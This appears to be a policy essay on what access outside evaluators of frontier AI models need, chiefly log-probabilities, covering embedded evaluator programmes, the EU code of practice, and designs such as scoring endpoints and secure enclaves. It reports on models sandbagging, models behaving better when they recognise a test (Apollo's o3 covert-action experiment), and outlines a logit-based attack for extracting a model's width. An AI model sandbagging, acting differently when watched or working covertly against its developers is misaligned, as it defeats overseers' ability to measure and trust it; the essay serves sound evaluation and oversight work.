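Evaluators with access to a helpful-only model may not need log-probabilities to find out what it knows. If the model answers a question, they can grade the answer instead of inferring knowledge from how it ranks four answer letters. Grading answers also works with reasoning switched on and for long tasks, as in SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One reply is that the helpful-only version is a different model, which may differ from the released one in knowledge as well as in willingness to answer. An evaluator can compare the two on questions that neither refuses. Similar scores would be some evidence that their knowledge is similar, but the refused questions may cover different subjects from the answered ones, as they did in Okonkwo and colleagues' medical test.

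Log-probabilities for the released model could help fill that gap. If the released model's most probable option matches the helpful-only model's answer on 90% of the refused questions, the helpful-only model is probably a good guide to the released model's knowledge. If they match on only 30%, either refusal training has changed the released model's knowledge or its first-token ranking is a poor measure of that knowledge. The evaluator could then investigate which, perhaps by fine-tuning the released model.

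The difference between the helpful-only and released versions matters more for some risks than for others. The helpful-only version is a fair approximation of what someone would have after stealing the weights and removing the refusals. A customer who tries to get around the safeguards has to work with the released model, so the evaluator also needs to know how well those safeguards hold.

Availability is a bigger problem, because a helpful-only model will answer dangerous requests and a developer therefore has good reason to give it to very few people and require strict security. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the safety-trained versions through their commercial APIs, so a university researcher testing a released model will rarely have access to a helpful-only version. By contrast, every customer could request log-probabilities from GPT-4o without negotiating with OpenAI or agreeing to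 restrictions on publication.

A helpful-only model also does not solve the problems of unlearning and sandbagging. If a developer removes knowledge before the two versions split, neither version will have it. A model trained to underperform may still do so after its refusals are removed, as Taylor and colleagues found. But sandbagging can also make option probabilities misleading, so this weakness supports fine-tuning access more than access to log-probabilities.

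### The embedded arrangements of late 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing evaluators inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, a team from METR now has "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and a workspace. METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR.

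METR's access may include log-probabilities, but this has not been established. Employee-like access makes it plausible, because Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, could read log-probabilities for Claude models in 2025. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that no standards yet existed for what information evaluators with this kind of access should see.

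METR may also have had little use for log-probabilities so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which fixed-option tests can hardly measure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the published assessment is an incomplete record of the measurements METR saw. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

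OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors have separate agreements and considerably different tasks. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on passages from OpenAI quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access described | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems, some staff, computing power | Four months |
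| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Not established |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Not established |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, at least one of them internal-only; transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks |

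OpenAI's general list of resources includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. Log-probabilities are not listed, but OpenAI presents these resources as examples, and each assessor's access depends on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its six-person team's access as "scoped".

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms but does not mention log-probabilities either. Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models it receives, but whether those tools can read probabilities depends on how OpenAI connects them. Transluce can also request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions, so if it asks for log-probabilities and OpenAI declines,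 its final report could provide the first clear evidence of a refusal.

Goodfire's access may already be enough to calculate log-probabilities, because anyone who can read a model's final internal state and last-layer weights can compute the probability of every token. METR's permission to sample from checkpoints is more limited, but it would at least allow repeated sampling.

The four assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None is designed to measure dangerous knowledge that a model refuses to state, so an evaluator of biological risk would gain little from them directly, even if all four organisations could read every logit.

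Critics of the programme have focused on how far it falls short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

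The agreements also limit what the public will learn. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

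A week after announcing the programme, OpenAI published some figures that are based on log-probabilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

A lower value means better prediction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards.

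Perplexity cannot replace log-probabilities for individual answers, because it averages over the whole text. In a text of a million tokens, lowering one token's log-probability by 5 would change the average log-probability by 0.000005. The published perplexity figures therefore do not show how a model ranks the answer options for any question.

Customers cannot check the perplexity figures on GPT-6 Astra because the API does not return log-probabilities for supplied text, which are needed to calculate perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. If the API returned prompt log-probabilities, competitors could make similar measurements on any text they chose. This may be one commercial reason to withhold the log-probabilities, though OpenAI has not said so. Pachocki's figures track progress in pretraining, the first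 stage of training on a very large body of text. Competitors' measurements would track it less directly because customers use models that have had further training.

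## Proposals and rules for giving evaluators more access

Several studies since 2023 have recommended that developers give outside evaluators log-probabilities, usually to make measurements more precise and rarely to uncover concealed capabilities. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers lists logits among the things evaluators may need, but does not require developers to provide them. The main objection to disclosure is security, which is a much weaker reason to withhold log-probabilities from a few vetted evaluators than from a public API.

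### What researchers asked for

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access the research required. The 15 papers about evaluation usually needed little more than sampled text and a family of related models to compare. Interviewees agreed that evaluators could learn a lot from inputs and outputs alone.

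Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted researchers, with output logits among its core features. They wanted logits included because research on robustness (how well a model copes with attacks and unfamiliar inputs) and standard measures such as perplexity rely on them. They did not argue that logits would reveal what a model knows when it refuses to answer.

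Counting the kinds of access used in published papers probably understates what researchers need. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, told Bucknall and Trager that access had determined which projects they pursued, so some work that needed logits may never have started. The papers also date from before April 2023, when few models reasoned at length before answering and OpenAI had not yet started restricting prompt log-probabilities.

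Stephen Casper and colleagues argued more broadly in a 2024 paper that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly to make the case for white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises their argument that evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and that evaluators' assumptions shape which ones they try. Explanations based on outputs alone may also get the causes of a model's behaviour wrong. Log-probabilities would do little about either problem. They give more detail about each input an evaluator tries, but they don't show what the model would do with inputs nobody thought of.

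A 2025 paper by Alejandro Tlaie and Jimmy Farrell is about how to secure such deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite it for the claim that deeper access can reveal hidden vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Casper and Tlaie both co-wrote Charnock and colleagues' paper, and Bucknall co-wrote Casper's, so the agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had written them.

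### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, each including everything in the one before it. They match the levels to three standards that the EU code uses to define "appropriate" measures.

| Level | Access to the model | Matching standard |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sampling before release, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chains of thought, the option to switch off content filters | "Best practice" |
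| AL2 | Log-probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the responses of content filters | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | All logits, activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; full access to content filters | "More innovative" |

Gradients show how a small change to each of the model's weights would change its error on a given text.

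The researchers consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers. They cite OpenAI's *Using logprobs*, a 2023 guide for ordinary customers, as evidence that log-probabilities belong at that level. By late 2026, OpenAI's strongest models returned no log-probabilities to any API user, so a feature that every customer could once request now counts as heightened access for selected evaluators.

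Charnock and colleagues value log-probabilities because evaluators can read a model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples, which reduces the variance of the results. They suggest that a developer who can offer only a short testing period could partly compensate by providing log-probabilities, since evaluators would need fewer samples.

Access to log-probabilities would bring a modest gain, since ten samples per question already give most of the precision of exact probabilities, and the gain nearly disappears when a model reasons before it answers. Sampling under restricted access is also quick, so it is unlikely to be why evaluators run out of time. External evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Log-probabilities would not have given them time to design new tests.

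Measuring performance more precisely is different from exposing a suppressed capability. For example, Taylor and colleagues trained a model called Cedar to imitate a weaker one. Evaluators with exact log-probabilities could have measured Cedar's lowered performance very precisely. To find hidden abilities, Charnock and colleagues look to fine-tuning, attacks on a model's internal states and helpful-only versions.

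Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, use the same three labels but define them differently. Both groups put logits in AL2, but Hurel and colleagues also put raw chains of thought there, whereas Charnock and colleagues include chains of thought in AL1. The parties to a contract promising "AL1 access" could therefore disagree about whether the evaluator may read the model's reasoning.

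The RUSI paper draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. The paper maps the security risks of access but does not try to determine how much access is sufficient. Hurel and colleagues cite *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) as observing that evaluators and developers have no agreed definition of minimum access.

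### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research wants deeper access because recent models can often tell a test from real use and may behave better during the test. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages from o3's reasoning in which it speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They could not have edited the reasoning with standard black-box access.

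A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's activations found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need access to activations, raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. Some developers can alter a model's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, and Apollo Research wants external evaluators to have an equivalent tool.

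Apollo Research's list of minimum requirements does not include log-probabilities. This is weak evidence that biological or chemical evaluators can do without them, because Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, and those tests seldom have a list of answers to score. As an evaluator, it would also benefit from the access it recommends.

Another of its proposals could indirectly give external evaluators access to log-probabilities. If a developer's own evaluators relied on a form of access, external evaluators would receive an equivalent unless the developer could show that the external evaluators did not need it. Jones, Tong and colleagues used log-probabilities from Claude models in their work on forecasting rare behaviour. If Anthropic used that method in a safety evaluation, external evaluators would have a claim to the same measurements under the proposal.

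### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models. They can comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that developers may choose another way to comply, and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

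Under Appendix 3.4 of the code, developers who sign it promise evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)", activations, gradients and chains of thought, along with the model versions that have the fewest safety mitigations. Appendix 3.5 extends the promise to independent external evaluators.

The words "as appropriate" give developers considerable discretion, and the same passage tells them to consider security risks. A developer who withheld logits from a test of long software tasks would probably still comply, because the evaluator would have little use for them. Withholding logits from an evaluator who needs them to score answer options would be harder to defend, though the developer could still argue that a helpful-only version was adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External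 Safety Testing* (2025) paraphrases the passage with "e.g." in place of "as appropriate", which makes the commitment look firmer than it is.

Developers also don't need external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions, or if they searched early enough and found no one qualified.

Other parts of the code address refusals and sandbagging more directly. Evaluation teams should have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Developers must also use elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, that minimise the risk of sandbagging. An evaluator could therefore ask for a version of the model that answers the question instead of refusing.

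The rules differ for testing after release. Under Measure 3.5, an adequate number of independent evaluators are to receive free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The measure does not mention logits. An evaluator testing a released model therefore has a stronger claim to a helpful-only version than to log-probabilities, even though Charnock and colleagues' levels might suggest the reverse.

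Developers must tell the EU's AI Office what access they gave external evaluators, or have the evaluators report this directly. The AI Office could use these reports to find out how often evaluators receive logits, which outsiders currently cannot determine.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard binds only those who agree to follow it.

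Under this wording, access depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who needs option probabilities could invoke it, but would first have to show that no other method would work. In describing the standard, Charnock and colleagues mention system prompts, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities, but not log-probabilities.

They add that the forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. The same principle would not get log-probabilities for an evaluator of GPT-6 Astra, because its users cannot get log-probabilities either.

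### How far the security argument reaches

According to Hurel and colleagues, AI companies are mainly concerned about loss of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering with their models. The RUSI paper sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, the reconstruction of a model's capabilities, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. OpenAI and Google gave no reason for leaving log-probabilities out of their newest models, so it is unclear how much these concerns influenced the decision.

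The extraction of model details is the best-documented risk. The 2024 attacks work because a model computes its very long list of logits from a much shorter list of internal values:

z = W g

Here g is the internal state for a given prompt, with h values, and W holds the weights of the final layer, with one row per token. Suppose an attacker collects the logits of m tokens for each of n prompts in an n × m table. The table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed n, m or h. To find h, the attacker must keep increasing both n and m until the rank stops growing, which requires more than h prompts and more than h tokens.

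For a model with a width of 4,096, this means at least 4,097 × 4,097 logits, or about 16.8 million. An evaluator who scores the letters A to D on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions collects 5,092 logits. The number of tokens matters even more than the total, because with only four tokens the rank can never exceed four, and this attack could not find the width however many questions the evaluator asked. Scoring the full text of answers involves many more tokens, so the developer would have to limit the number of scores in that case.

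The risk of distillation, which means training a new model to copy an existing one from its outputs, also depends on how much output is released. Bucknall and Trager noted in 2023 that sampled text alone was enough to copy some capabilities cheaply, and customers can already buy text in large quantities. Complete lists of log-probabilities would make copying more efficient because they show how likely every alternative was at each position. But four scores for each of 1,273 questions, at two bytes per score, come to about 10 kilobytes, which is too little to copy much of a model's general ability.

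Even honest evaluators could leak information. Charnock and colleagues point out that an organisation working with several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A leaked table of option scores could embarrass a developer or show which hazardous topics the model knows well. A stolen login for a helpful-only model would be much more dangerous, because the thief could ask the model new questions. Yet Charnock and colleagues place helpful-only models in AL1 and log-probabilities in AL2. Their order reflects how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see, which is a reasonable guide to the risk of losing trade secrets but a poor guide to the risk of misuse.

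Misuse is a better reason not to offer option scores to every customer. If the scores reveal knowledge that a model declines to state, anyone could submit a dangerous question with a list of possible answers and see which one the model scores highest. If they don't, evaluators lose little by not having them. Either way, the case for giving scores to vetted evaluators is stronger than the case for giving them to the public.

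### Designs that reveal less

Developers have options between offering log-probabilities to all API users and withholding them entirely. The following designs differ in what they reveal and how much the evaluator has to take on trust.

| Design | What the evaluator can learn | What it exposes | What the evaluator takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| An endpoint that scores only submitted options | The ranking of the options, and their probabilities if the developer returns them | Very little, if the options are a few fixed letters | That the scores come from the right model |
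| Rounded or rate-limited log-probabilities | The same, with some ties between close options | More than option scores, but less than unrestricted log-probabilities | That the scores come from the right model |
| Scoring run by the developer | Whatever the two sides agree on | The test questions, to the developer | Most of the result |
| On-site access | Anything up to full access to the model | Whatever the evaluator sees and remembers | Comparatively little |
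| Secure hardware | Results that both sides approved in advance | Neither the weights nor the questions, if it works as intended | The hardware and the program it runs |

Bucknall and Trager briefly describe the first design, which they call "scoring". The user specifies the tokens of interest, and the API returns their logits or probabilities. Google's former interface for scoring candidate answers, which Street and colleagues used, shows that this design is practical.

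The developer could also limit what the endpoint returns. The name of the top option is enough to compute a benchmark score. Returning each option's share of the four options' combined probability would also show the model's relative confidence, which is 80% for C in the running example. Returning the actual probabilities would further show how rarely the model would write any of the four letters.

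The endpoint would add little for models that always reason, such as GPT-6 Astra, because it would have to score the options after many separate chains of thought, and counting the model's written answers would work almost as well.

An evaluator loses surprisingly little information when logprobs are rounded. In the running example, the logprobs of C, D, B and A are −4.83, −6.91, −7.42 and −7.82. Rounded to the nearest whole number, they become −5, −7, −7 and −8. D and B are now tied, but C still comes first, and its share falls only from 80% to 76%. Rounding also blurs the pattern that reveals a model's width, although it is not established how coarse the rounding would have to be to stop a determined attacker.

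Extraction needs far more model outputs than evaluation does, so a rate limit can allow evaluation while hindering extraction. The EU code already lists output rate limiting among the ways to protect a model's weights from theft. A cap of 100,000 scores per evaluator would allow 19 passes through WMDP's biology questions but provide only 0.6% of the logits needed to find a width of 4,096. About 168 evaluators would have to pool their allowances to collect enough. Pooling would be a concern with a public API, where one person can open many accounts, but hardly with a handful of organisations the developer knows by name.

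If the developer runs the scoring itself, the evaluator has to hand over the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that discussions of access have concentrated on the developer's security and neglected the evaluator's privacy, and that the results are hard to fully trust without that privacy. A developer that has seen the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. The EU code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without permission, but an evaluator may have no way to check that they comply.

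An evaluator can check some of the scores by sampling. Suppose the developer reports a 50% share for option C when the true share is 80%. A hundred replies restricted to the option letters would contain about 80 Cs, six standard errors above the 50 implied by the reported share. This check requires an API that can restrict replies, sample at temperature 1 and turn reasoning off.

Bucknall and Trager also describe a proposal by OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The evaluator writes a test program using mock data and a mock model, and the program then runs remotely on the real system. The developer can inspect the program before it runs and see exactly what it will return.

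On-site access relies more on rules than on technology. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, supervised rooms for reading documents, and permissions limited to what each person's role requires. These precautions take up the developer's staff time, but on-site access lets the evaluator follow up an unexpected result with a new test on the same day, which a fixed scoring endpoint may not allow.

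Secure hardware could in principle protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that hides the program and data inside it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. It can also produce cryptographic proof of which program it ran. The developer would load the model, the evaluator would load the questions, and only the agreed scores would come out. The EU code mentions this kind of protection as a safeguard for model weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can use them reliably at scale. Current enclaves, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time.

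Each of these designs needs someone to decide who qualifies. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board that is independent of the developer's own research, or an outside organisation that acts as an intermediary between developers and researchers. They acknowledge that setting fair criteria and defining what counts as research would be difficult. Such a scheme could easily exclude a small university group.
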